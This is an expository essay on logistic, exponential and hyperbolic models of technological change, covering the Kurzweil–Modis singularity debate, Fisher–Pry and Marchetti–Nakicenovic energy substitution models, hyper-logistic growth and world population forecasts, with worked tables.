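# Logistic and S-curve readings of accelerating technological change

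## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Technological change has sped up over history, and forecasters disagree about how long the acceleration can last. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it to continue into the middle of this century and culminate in a singularity, which he describes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) as "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, thinks the pace of change is now at or near its maximum and will soon start to fall.

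Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that a central graph in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* plots dates he had collected himself. They mark turning points from the big bang to the Internet, which get closer together toward the present. When Modis extended the dates along an exponential, he got further turning points in 2009 and 2015, and a new one every six days by 2022. When he fitted an S-curve instead, the next two fell in 2033 and 2078. He reports that the S-curve fitted only slightly better, so most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the choice of curve.

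### Three laws of growth

Let y be the size of whatever is growing and y′ its growth per unit of time. The three curves differ in their proportional growth rate, y′/y, which stays constant on an exponential, rises on a hyperbola and falls on a logistic curve.

Exponential growth obeys

y′ = ky

where k is a positive constant. Savings at a fixed rate of interest are the everyday case. The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), with y₀ the starting size, and y doubles every 0.69/k years for as long as the law holds. An exponential has no landmarks. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" where such a curve turns explosive, and Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied by drawing one exponential at four vertical scales. The apparent knee slid from time 70 to time 7, though the curve was the same in every panel.

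Hyperbolic growth obeys

y′ = ky²

so the proportional growth rate is ky and doubles whenever y doubles. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite stretch of time, in the way that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The solution, y = 1/(k(t* − t)), reaches infinity at the date t*.

The best-known hyperbola describes world population. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not expect a literal infinity, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* made clear when the paper came out. *Doomsday* fitted a curve to 24 population estimates, the latest for 1958. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the best fit made growth depend on roughly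 the square of population. He adds that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was larger than the curve predicted. But its proportional growth rate had been falling since the 1960s, so for three decades the total alone did not show that growth had stopped following the fitted law. In October 2026, the world holds a little over eight billion people.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of how AI might speed up its own development, puts exponential and hyperbolic growth into one family of equations, y′ = ky^r. Growth is exponential when r = 1, and for any r above 1, y reaches infinity at a finite date, t*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks a real quantity would get there. He says a hyperbola can be a good model of one stretch of growth, but some limit that the equation leaves out takes over before t*.

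The logistic equation writes a limit in from the start:

y′ = ky(1 − y/L)

L is the ceiling, and the factor in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. While y is small that factor is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. As y nears L the factor goes to zero and growth stops. Modis puts the same law in words: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. The solution is

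y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

and three numbers fix it completely:

- **k**, the growth rate, is the proportional rate at which y grows while it is still far below the ceiling. It also sets the steepness of the whole curve: the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years.
- **L**, the ceiling, is the level at which the curve flattens out.
- **t₀** is the date of the inflection point, when y stands at exactly half of L and absolute growth is at its fastest, kL/4 per year.

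Plotting y′, the rate of change, against time gives a symmetrical bell curve that peaks at t₀. When Modis forecasts a peak in the rate of change, he means the top of such a curve. The phrase "slowing down" can mislead because a logistic curve's proportional growth rate falls from the start, while its absolute growth rate rises until t₀.

To compare the curves, suppose that y is 1 in year 0 and k is 0.1 in all three equations, and that the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

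| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| 10 | infinite | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| 20 | | 7.39 | 6.95 |
| 30 | | 20.1 | 16.9 |
| 46 | | 99.5 | 50.1 |
| 60 | | 403 | 80.3 |
| 80 | | 2,981 | 96.8 |

In the first two years, only very precise measurements could distinguish the three curves. The hyperbola separates from the others first. Its doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and it goes to infinity at year 10. The exponential and logistic curves stay within 2 percent of each other for that decade and are only 6 percent apart after twenty years. The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The logistic curve takes 7.0 years to grow from 1 to 2, 7.8 years from 8 to 16, and 13.3 years from 32 to 64, then levels off before doubling again.

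Modis suggests treating the exponential and the S-curve as plainly different once the gap between them reaches 15 percent. The S-curve is then at about 13 percent of its ceiling, so a roughly sevenfold rise is still to come. In the example this happens shortly before year 28. Errors in real data may hide the difference for longer.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law concerns evolution in general, with technology as its latest branch. Each stage of evolution produces methods that are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money and effort into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

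His main evidence is the price of computation. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. For technology as a whole, he estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade and that this doubling time was also shrinking. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

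A simple model stands behind this. Suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. The result is an ordinary exponential. Now let spending on computers grow exponentially too, and make the growth of knowledge proportional to spending times power. The solution becomes a double exponential. (The formula Kurzweil prints at this point has the square of time in its exponent, which is a milder kind of growth, but his starting equations do yield what he says they yield.)

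Double exponential growth is super-exponential, since its proportional rate keeps rising, but it does not become infinite at any finite date. Ord derives it from y′ = y log(y), which lies between the equations for exponential and hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil writes that growth rates at his singularity remain finite, though extraordinarily large, so he is not using the word in its mathematical sense. Other writers see hyperbolic growth in the same long history. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* describes the rate of change on Earth as apparently hyperbolic, with a singularity due within decades, but reports that the trend is not expected to hold.

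Kurzweil also uses S-curves, but for individual methods, which he calls "paradigms". Each paradigm grows along an S-curve until its potential is exhausted, then a new one takes over and the overall exponential continues. He counted Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and expected it to end by 2019. He accepts that overall growth has an ultimate limit, set by how much intelligence matter and energy can support, and expects it to be reached after this century but within a couple of centuries.

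### Marchetti and Modis

The S-curve school grew partly out of earlier work in energy forecasting. Cesare Marchetti (1927–2023), an Italian physicist with a background in nuclear research, joined the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, in 1974. There he and Nebojsa Nakicenovic developed the logistic substitution model, in which the market shares of competing technologies follow S-curves. Marchetti later found such curves in railways, revolutions and the output of composers. A colleague recalls in IIASA's *In Memory of Cesare Marchetti 1927-2023* (2023) that Marchetti plotted the data by hand on logarithmic paper and estimated the curves' ceilings by eye.

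Modis earned a doctorate in particle physics at Columbia University and did research at CERN before Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, hired him to lead a group of management consultants. He later founded his own forecasting firm, Growth Dynamics. He builds on Marchetti's work but applies the logistic curve more broadly, to the pace of change as a whole. In 2002 he forecast that this pace was about to start falling, and he stands by that forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written some twenty years later.

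Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technological trends and found that growth curves were still among the most popular methods. They also repeat earlier work's warning that success depends on picking a suitable curve.

### Three claims that need separating

People who argue that technological change will slow tend to conflate three claims: that every growth process ends, that this one follows a logistic curve, and that it is now at its inflection point.

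Every growth process eventually ends because matter and energy are finite, a nearly trivial point that Kurzweil accepts as readily as Modis does. But this gives almost no indication of when growth will end. In the example above, raising the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 moves the inflection point from year 46 to year 92, but changes the value in year 10 only from 2.67 to 2.72. Someone living in year 10 could be certain that growth would end and still not know whether to expect the inflection point in their lifetime.

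The claim that growth follows a logistic curve is much stronger. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, holds that every exponential in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve, and his 2006 review makes the same claim about all natural growth. But growth can end in other ways. It can overshoot and collapse, or it can level off along an asymmetric S such as the Gompertz curve, which has its inflection at 37 percent of the ceiling, compared with 50 percent for the logistic curve. Ord allows for a process that follows a hyperbola until it nears an upper bound. To expect a logistic curve, one needs a reason why growth should slow in proportion to the share of the ceiling used up. Rabbits in a fenced field meet this condition because the grass is limited and each additional rabbit eats some of it. For technological change in general, it is far less obvious what limited resource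 would play the same role.

Modis and Kurzweil both see technology as a chain of S-curves, each taking over from the last. Kurzweil thinks the chain will keep climbing exponentially for as long as matters to anyone now alive. Modis argues that the small curves together follow a larger S-curve, called an envelope, which also saturates. He may be right, but his claim requires separate evidence, because a chain of small S-curves looks the same on the lower part of a large S-curve as it does on a true exponential.

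Placing the inflection point now has the strongest implications, because the logistic curve is symmetrical. If the midpoint is today, the ceiling is twice today's level, and as much growth lies ahead as behind. Modis had put the peak of cosmic change in the mid-1990s, and in 2012 he inferred from this that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to run. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) suggests more cautiously that complexity "may be at a historical peak". The fitted maximum now lies between the Internet, which he dates to 1995, and AI, which he dates to 2023, somewhat nearer to AI. That is about two decades later than his earlier peak, but the newer fit uses a different and shorter list of turning points, which may account for some or all of the shift.

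## How the logistic substitution model works

When one technology replaces another, the new one's market share can't exceed 100 percent, so forecasters don't need to estimate a ceiling. Each customer it wins also leaves one fewer to win. Fisher and Pry (1971) used these two facts in *A simple substitution model of technological change* to forecast competition between two technologies. Marchetti and Nakicenovic later extended the method to several, and much of the S-curve school's confidence comes from their results with energy markets.

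### Two competing technologies

John Fisher and Robert Pry, researchers at General Electric, assumed that once a new product has taken a few percent of a market, it will go on to take the rest. They also assumed that the proportional growth rate of its share is proportional to the share the old product still holds. If F is the newcomer's share, written as a fraction, this is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1:

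F′ = kF(1 − F)

The old product has the remaining 1 − F. Solving for F and dividing one share by the other gives

F/(1 − F) = e^(k(t − t₀))

so the ratio of new to old grows exponentially from start to finish, even while F itself is levelling off. Taking logarithms turns the exponential into a straight line:

ln(F/(1 − F)) = k(t − t₀)

The slope is k, and the line crosses zero at t₀, when the two products have equal shares. A forecaster plots the left-hand side for the years on record, draws a line through the points and extends it.

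Suppose a new technology had 10 percent of the market in 1900 and 50 percent in 1950. The ratio of new to old rose from 1/9 to 1, a ninefold increase in fifty years, so k is (ln 9)/50, or about 0.044 per year. By 2000 the ratio grows ninefold again, to 9, which is a share of 90 percent. Going from 10 to 90 percent always multiplies the ratio by 81, so it takes (ln 81)/k years, which is 100 years here. Fisher and Pry called this the takeover time. At the same k, the share is 1 percent in about 1845 and 99 percent in about 2055.

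Fisher and Pry fitted the line to 17 substitutions. Their table, reprinted in Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977), gives takeover times of 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber, 42 years for open-hearth steelmaking replacing the Bessemer process, and 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open hearth. When time is rescaled so that every case has the same takeover time, the points fall close to a single curve. The main outliers come from synthetic rubber, which had heavy support during the Second World War.

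The table also lists 1981, ten years after the paper appeared, as the midpoint for plastic replacing metal in cars, with a takeover time of 16 years. That would have given plastic a 90 percent share by 1989, but metal still makes up most of a car's weight. A new material's share may stop well short of the 100 percent limit.

### Several competitors

*Primary energy substitution models* (Marchetti, 1977) applied the substitution rules to primary energy, meaning fuels and other energy sources before they are converted into electricity or petrol. The two-technology model fails here because coal took share from wood for decades and then lost share to oil, and a straight line cannot describe a share that rises and then falls.

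Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, got round this by giving each technology three phases: growth, saturation and decline. In growth and decline its share follows a Fisher–Pry line, up or down. In saturation it gets whatever the others leave. A year later, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) published a revised version under the same title, with this procedure:

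1. They list the technologies in order of appearance.
2. For each technology in growth or decline, they fit ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β, where f is its share of the whole market. The slope α is positive for a growing technology and negative for a declining one, and β places the line in time.
3. They pick out the oldest technology whose share is still growing. This is the saturating one, and its share is 100 percent minus all the others.
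4. They calculate ln(f/(1 − f)) for this remainder over time. It bends over, peaks and starts to fall. On the way down it straightens for a while, until newer competitors grow large enough to bend it again. They end the saturation phase when the ratio of the curve's curvature to its slope is smallest, which is roughly where it is straightest.
5. From then on the technology declines along a straight line, with the slope it had at that moment. The next-oldest technology becomes the remainder, and the procedure repeats until the newest one has its turn.

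A made-up market with three fuels shows how the remainder behaves. Wood starts with 20 percent and follows a line with slope −0.05 per year, oil starts with 5 percent and follows a line with slope 0.05, and coal gets the rest.

| Year | Wood (%) | Oil (%) | Coal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 28.0 | 68.7 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 51.4 | 47.4 |

Coal rises to a peak of just under 80 percent around year 15 and then falls, though nobody has fitted a curve to coal.

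The procedure allows only one technology to saturate at a time, and new technologies have no effect on those already in decline. Marchetti and Nakicenovic worked out these rules from a few cases rather than from theory, then found that the rules also fit nearly all the other cases they tried.

### The evidence from energy markets

The two IIASA studies used 60 data sets to produce about 300 cases. These covered the world, single countries, and parts of the energy system such as electricity generation. Marchetti and Nakicenovic describe the fit as consistently high.

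Their main example is world primary energy from 1860 to 1974. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1 percent of the market to 50 percent, and coal, oil and gas grew at almost the same rate. (On a Fisher–Pry line this climb takes (ln 99)/k years, nearly the same as the takeover time.) Each source peaked at 60 or 70 percent of the market at most, because the next one was already growing. Substitution was faster in smaller markets, and oil in West Germany took only about 25 years.

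A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a forecasting method, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic's test on part of the record is more interesting. They fitted their lines to data from 1900 to 1920 alone and ran them forward for fifty years. The curves stayed close to the actual shares of wood, coal and oil. For natural gas, which had only 2 percent of the market in 1920, the error grew to about 7 percentage points. They thought this small for a forecast that spanned a depression and a world war. But gas had a share of about 22 percent in 1971, by Peterka's figures, so the forecast was off by roughly a third of the actual share. Marchetti did better with oil in the United States. Peterka reports that Marchetti used data from before 1940 to calculate its share up to 1970 to within one percent.

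These out-of-sample tests, which check a fitted curve against data not used to fit it, are the model's best support. But they test only the slopes and positions of the lines. The researchers of the 1970s already knew which fuels would matter between 1920 and 1970, and they had chosen their rules from cases whose outcomes they knew.

The data are also too coarse to distinguish the logistic curve from its alternatives, as Peterka and Fleck (1978) concede in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, the theoretical volume of the same project. The project kept the logistic because it was simple. The wood figures looked suspiciously smooth, and there were none for the years after 1950, so Peterka filled the gap with projections from the earlier course of the substitution. These problems probably matter little, because the other curves moved by no more than a few percent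 of the market when Marchetti and Nakicenovic left wood out.

### Wars, prices and the authors' warnings

Marchetti and Nakicenovic were struck by how little historical events seemed to disturb the trend lines. "It is as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock," they wrote. Two world wars, a depression and partition greatly affected Germany's total energy consumption but had little effect on the shares of the different fuels. Deviations faded and the old trend resumed.

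Some of this steadiness comes from measuring shares, since a slump that cuts demand for every fuel by a fifth leaves their shares unchanged. Some also comes from the charts' scale. On a scale of ln(f/(1 − f)) running from 1 to 99 percent, a rise from 50 to 57 percent takes up only 3 percent of the chart's height, so errors of several points near the middle are hard to see. The authors warn that the top and bottom of their charts, by contrast, exaggerate small changes.

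There were also exceptions. Oil's share in Germany jumped from 1 to 3 percent in the 1930s, and they could only guess that preparations for war were the reason. In France the lines have a kink at the Second World War. They say the lines fit again if one assumes that the French system hibernated under the occupation and removes those five years. That may be a fair description of occupied France, but removing the years that don't fit is a poor way to show that the war made no difference.

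Marchetti and Nakicenovic are more tentative about prices. They argue that the oil price rises after 1973 were not enough to change the rates of substitution, since similar changes in the past had not done so. They suggest that the prices of competing fuels adjust to each other quickly, but call this a hypothesis that needs more study. They also say that data up to 1965 would have been enough to predict the peak of West German oil consumption around 1973, which would mean that the oil crisis didn't cause it. Their chart for this prediction also shows oil virtually disappearing from West Germany by 2000, which did not happen.

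They were frank about the risks of using the charts for prediction:

- **Early growth can mislead.** Outside money often pushes a new energy source up quickly at first. Growth then slows, usually at 2 or 3 percent of the market, though natural gas kept up its early pace to as much as 10 percent. A line drawn through the first few years will be too steep.
- **The model can't predict new entrants.** This limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In the world market a newcomer makes little difference for its first fifty years, but in a fast-moving market like West Germany's there is much less time.
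- **Nuclear power had too short a record.** They could place the start of its line but not the slope. They assumed that it would reach 6 percent of world energy in 2000 and tried 10 percent as an alternative. For solar or fusion power, both the slope and the starting date were hypothetical.

Despite these warnings, they firmly concluded that coal would fade fairly fast, natural gas would dominate for fifty years, and solar, geothermal and fusion energy would play a negligible part. They added that predictions were "not really part of our research task". In the first of the two reports, they had said the model was appropriate for prediction because the fits were so good.

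### Society as a learning system

Marchetti (1980), in *Society as a Learning System*, offered a reason why so many processes should follow the same curve. He proposed that a society learns in the way a person does, that learning is a random search with filters, and that random searches produce logistic curves. He supported this with examples of growing scale:

- a child's vocabulary, as a fraction of the 2,500 or so words in everyday use
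- the chemical elements discovered between about 1750 and 1850, as a fraction of about 50
- the efficiency of steam engines, lamps and ammonia plants, as a fraction of the thermodynamic maximum
- the world's primary energy shares.

In each case he plotted the logarithm of the fraction achieved divided by the fraction remaining and got a nearly straight line. He concluded that prices and resources "do not appear necessary to describe the system".

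The logistic model assumes both that the stock of possible discoveries is fixed and that each discovery makes the next one easier. Without the second assumption, chemists searching at random for elements would find them fastest at the start and then more and more slowly as the stock ran down. The second assumption seems reasonable for chemists who share methods through journals, or for a child who uses known words to learn new ones.

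Fleck, who wrote part of the theoretical volume with Peterka, compared the spread of a technology to the spread of flu. Infection requires contact between someone who has the disease and someone who doesn't, and the number of such contacts is proportional to F(1 − F), as in the logistic equation. Peterka and Fleck note that the speed of the process can only be measured once it is under way, so the theory predicts the shape of the curve but not how long the process will take.

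Marchetti's ceilings also differ in kind. Thermodynamics sets the maximum efficiency of a machine, regardless of what engineers do. But Marchetti defined his set of 50 elements as those within reach of the chemistry of the time, which in practice means those that chemists found. They later found other stable elements, including argon and neon. He treated industrial innovations the same way, dividing lists of inventions that had started new industries into waves. The running total in each wave followed a logistic curve toward the number of items on its list, which was 21 for the first. Each total was guaranteed to reach 100 percent, because the length of the list was the ceiling. He then extrapolated from three waves to a fourth that would peak around 1990.

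### Peterka's derivation from investment

Václav Peterka, on leave at IIASA from the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, tried to explain the straight lines with economics. He started from an industry that pays for its own growth. Let P be the output of one technology, p the market price, c the cost of producing one unit, and a the investment needed to add one unit of capacity. If the producer puts all the profit into expansion, then

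aP′ = P(p − c)

and output grows at the proportional rate (p − c)/a.

Now take an old technology with cost c₁ and a new one with cost c₂. Suppose that they sell at the same price and need the same investment per unit of capacity. Subtracting one growth rate from the other makes the price drop out:

growth rate of new − growth rate of old = (c₁ − c₂)/a

The ratio of new output to old output therefore grows exponentially at this rate as long as the cost gap stays the same. This ratio is also the ratio of market shares, so the result is a Fisher–Pry line with k = (c₁ − c₂)/a. If the new technology saves 5 dollars a year on each unit of capacity, and each unit costs 100 dollars to build, k is 0.05 and the takeover time is 88 years. Doubling the saving would halve the takeover time to 44 years.

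Shares behave more regularly than total output because swings in price or demand affect both producers and cancel out, while short-lived changes in cost average out over the decades. Peterka showed that the line stays nearly straight between 10 and 90 percent even if one technology needs twice as much investment as the other. With more than two technologies, his equations give a straight line for the logarithm of the ratio between any two of them, such as oil and coal. He regarded Marchetti's rules as a good approximation to this. For nuclear power, which had almost no history to fit, he estimated the slope from West German construction and production costs.

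In Peterka's theory, the general price level cancels out, but k depends entirely on the difference in costs, so the theory doesn't support the idea that prices and costs are irrelevant. If one technology becomes steadily cheaper while its rival does not, the line bends. Peterka and Fleck list as a possible weak point the requirement that the difference in profits stay constant over long periods, apart from short fluctuations. They suggest inferring from the straight lines that profit differences were in fact stable. That's a fair reading of the past, but it gives no assurance that the differences will remain stable.

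The assumption that each technology finances its own growth drew criticism inside IIASA. Spinrad (1979), in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, pointed out that the assumption describes centrally planned economies, whereas in a market economy capital moves in and out of an industry depending on what it could earn elsewhere. He also objected that the price in a capital-intensive industry is nearly always higher than the operating cost, so Peterka's equation makes even an uneconomic technology grow exponentially.

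Spinrad proposed a second model for market economies, in which each technology contributes to the growth of the industry's profits in proportion to its existing capacity. It leads to equations of the same form, though he admitted that the rule was "entirely arbitrary". Neither model explains why investors don't put all new money into the best technology at once, as they would if they cared only about returns. Spinrad's answer was that people feel safer building what they have built before, and know its costs better. This would explain why a technology's growth depends on how much of it already exists, but neither model derives these effects of caution and experience from economics.

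### Shares and open-ended quantities

The substitution model predicts only each fuel's share of the market, so forecasting how much coal people will burn also requires an estimate of the market's total size. Marchetti (1984), in *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*, wrote that for the total he "could not find an equally stringent logic". World energy consumption had grown by 2.3 percent a year for about a century, and he assumed 3 percent a year from then on. Over the 75 years from 1975 to 2050, the total grows about 9.2-fold at 3 percent and about 5.5-fold at 2.3 percent. The higher rate therefore raises the forecast tonnage of every fuel by about two thirds, while market shares stay the same. Even at the lower rate, a fuel could lose half its share in that time and still almost triple its output.

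In the same paper Marchetti fitted logistic curves to the length of gas pipelines, which, unlike a market share, has no fixed ceiling of 100 percent. He therefore needed a third number, the final length, and tried different values until the plotted points formed a straight line, as judged by eye. This gave final lengths of 160,000 kilometres of major pipelines for the European Community, 60,000 for West Germany and 30,000 for Italy, with each network about half finished. He guessed that these figures were accurate to within 10 percent.

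The forecast depends heavily on the third number, the ceiling. In the earlier example, a newcomer has 10 percent of a market in 1900 and 50 percent in 1950, and the model gives it 90 percent in 2000 because a market share cannot exceed 100 percent. If the figures were instead 10 and 50 thousand kilometres of pipeline, a logistic curve with any ceiling above 50 thousand could pass exactly through both points, and each ceiling would give a different forecast.

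| Ceiling (thousand km) | Length in 2000 (thousand km) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 200 | 136 |
| 1,000 | 215 |
| none (exponential) | 250 |

More data points would rule out some of these ceilings, but only if growth had already slowed enough to be distinguishable from noise. With shares, the ceiling is 100 percent by definition, so two good observations determine the line. Marchetti and Nakicenovic, who forecast half a century of fuel shares from twenty years of data, therefore had an easier problem than predicting where an open-ended quantity will level off.

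Some measures of performance can be expressed as fractions of a physical maximum, as Marchetti did with the efficiency of engines. There is no agreed maximum for the speed of computers or the output of an economy. In such fields, substitution can finish without growth slowing. Computers, for example, kept getting faster after transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

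## How a process with a ceiling can grow faster than exponentially

Many of the trends behind talk of a singularity are super-exponential, and a logistic curve can't reproduce them. Dividing the logistic equation by y gives the proportional growth rate:

y′/y = k(1 − y/L)

A logistic curve's proportional growth rate, k(1 − y/L), is always below k and falls as y rises. The curve therefore grows more slowly than an exponential from the start, and its doubling times lengthen. Kurzweil's doubling times for computing power per dollar got shorter, and no choice of k, L and t₀ will produce that pattern, because raising the ceiling only brings the curve closer to an exponential. The Gompertz curve can't produce it either, because its proportional growth rate varies with ln(L/y), which also falls throughout.

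So even if Modis is right that every exponential is the start of some logistic curve, his claim doesn't apply to super-exponential trends. Such a trend can still have a ceiling. It may follow a different equation with a built-in limit, it may be the sum of several S-curves, or it may be an S-curve in a variable other than calendar time.

### Hyperbolic growth with a limit built in

Kriegel, Mende and Grauer (1983), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of World Energy Consumption and World Population*, added a ceiling to hyperbolic growth. Two of them worked at the East German Academy of Sciences and the third at IIASA. Their "hyper-logistic" equation is

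y′ = ay^p(1 − y/L)^q

where a sets the pace, p the strength of the acceleration and q the strength of the braking. With p = q = 1 it is the ordinary logistic equation. When p is above 1, growth starts out as a hyperbola. The proportional growth rate is

y′/y = ay^(p−1)(1 − y/L)^q

and its two factors pull in opposite directions as y rises. Far below the ceiling the first factor dominates and growth is super-exponential. If p = q = 2 and the ceiling is 100, the proportional rate is eight times as high at y = 10 as at y = 1, and fifteen times as high at y = 33. Then it falls, and by y = 90 it is back to about where it began.

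If p and q are equal, the proportional growth rate peaks at a fraction (p − 1)/(2p − 1) of the ceiling. This is a quarter of the ceiling for p = 1.5, a third for p = 2 and two fifths for p = 3. The inflection point is at half the ceiling in every case. A hyper-logistic curve's proportional growth rate therefore peaks before its absolute growth does, whereas the logistic curve has no such earlier peak.

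Kriegel and colleagues derived the hyperbola from a chain of processes, each growing at a proportional rate set by the size of the next one up. A chain with one level, driven by a constant input, grows exponentially. With two levels it grows as a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, and as levels are added it approaches a hyperbola. Three levels are enough to come within about 1 percent of the hyperbola halfway to the date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite. A chain with a finite number of levels never becomes infinite, so data that look hyperbolic don't imply a true singularity. A second chain of the same kind slows the growth, and the equation multiplies the two chains together.

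Kriegel and colleagues fitted the equation to world energy consumption and world population, and found p to be about 1.5 for energy and about 3 for population. Both are well above the logistic value of 1, so the data support super-exponential growth, but they contain almost no information about the ceiling. Kriegel and colleagues acknowledge this. They got their ceilings by assuming that p equals q and that the proportional growth rate had peaked at a particular date.

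Those two assumptions determine the ceiling. For population, the assumed peak year is 1975, when there were about 4 billion people. With p = q = 3, the peak comes at two fifths of the ceiling, so the ceiling is 10 billion. If q were half or twice as large as p, the ceiling would be 7 or 16 billion, respectively, and the fit to the data would be just as good. For energy, moving the assumed peak from 1970 to 1974 raised the ceiling from 27 to 35 terawatts.

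The energy forecast by Kriegel and colleagues was too high. Even their lowest curve has the world using more than 20 terawatts by 2000, but figures in the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) imply that consumption has only now reached about 21. Kriegel and colleagues had assumed that growth would return to the old curve after the energy crisis of the 1970s.

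### Adding S-curves together

A sum of ordinary logistic curves can also grow faster than exponentially for a while. Suppose one technology has a ceiling of 10, a k of 0.05 and its midpoint in year 0, and a second has a ceiling of 1,000, a k of 0.1 and its midpoint in year 150.

| Year | First curve | Second curve | Total | Proportional growth (% per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
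| 30 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 90 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| 120 | 10.0 | 47.4 | 57.4 | 7.9 |
| 150 | 10.0 | 500.0 | 510.0 | 4.9 |
| 180 | 10.0 | 952.6 | 962.6 | 0.5 |

From about year 60 to year 127, the total's proportional growth rate rises even though each curve's own rate falls throughout. The total's rate is the average of the two curves' rates, weighted by size. The first curve, which has nearly stopped growing, initially has most of the weight. As the second curve grows, it gains weight, and the average rises toward its much higher rate.

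The acceleration can last only if later curves are faster. The total's proportional growth rate is a weighted average of the curves' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and no logistic curve's rate exceeds its k. If every curve had a k of 0.05, the total could never grow by more than 5 percent a year, however many curves there were. Its growth rate could recover after each lull, but it couldn't keep reaching new highs.

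The long-run trend of such a succession, its envelope, depends on how much each curve raises the ceiling and how soon the next one arrives. If each new curve raises the ceiling tenfold and comes a century after the last, the envelope grows exponentially, at an average of 2.3 percent a year. If the gaps instead halve each time, from 100 years to 50, then 25 and so on, the envelope is hyperbolic, and infinitely many curves would fit into 200 years.

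Changing the time axis can have the same effect. If progress follows a logistic curve when plotted against a count of events, and the events come closer and closer together, the same progress can be super-exponential when plotted against calendar years. Modis measures time this way, by milestone number. Kriegel and colleagues made a smaller adjustment of the same kind. They left 1914 to 1949 out of their fits and assumed that growth was slower in that period, which delayed the energy system's development by about 21 years. The objection to removing the occupation years from the French energy data applies here too.

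### World population

World population is the best historical case because its growth was close to hyperbolic for centuries and then clearly ceased to be. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) report in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* that, over five centuries of data, the proportional growth rate kept rising until around 1970.

On a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t*, the proportional growth rate at date t is 1/(t* − t), so growth rates show where population departed from von Foerster's "doomsday" curve. With t* in late 2026, the curve requires growth of 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2 percent in 1977, 3.1 percent in 1995 and 9 percent in 2016. Population was already growing about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, faster than the curve required, and this early lead is why the total was still above the curve in 1994. But growth declined after the 1960s while the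 required rate kept rising, and from 1995 to 2024 actual growth averaged about 1.3 percent a year.

Forecasters had also made estimates that were too low. Marchetti and his co-authors point out that in 1951 the United Nations (UN) estimated that the world's population would be 3.0 to 3.6 billion in 1980. The actual population that year was about 4.45 billion.

Researchers disagree about why growth was hyperbolic. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) derive hyperbolic growth by assuming that growth is proportional to the number of possible pairs of people, since reproduction takes two. But that would mean each person has twice as many children in a world with twice as many people, which is hard to believe. The spread of ideas is a better explanation. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million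 years the growth rate was roughly proportional to population. In Kremer's model, population and technology raise each other's growth.

Bellina and colleagues also argue that the infinity arises only because time is treated as continuous. If the same process advances in discrete steps, the total is finite at every step, however fast it grows. That doesn't explain the break, though, because growth fell below the rate the curve required about fifty years before 2026.

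Marchetti and his co-authors argue that the logistic curve fits most animal populations well because the resources in their niche are fixed, but that humans keep inventing ways to get more. A new logistic curve therefore starts from the ceiling of the old one, or before the old one has levelled off. They fitted England's population with two curves. The first had a ceiling of 5 million, set by medieval technology, and the second added 48 million, with its midpoint in 1892. In Japan, an industrial-era curve added 103 million people to an earlier base of 33 million.

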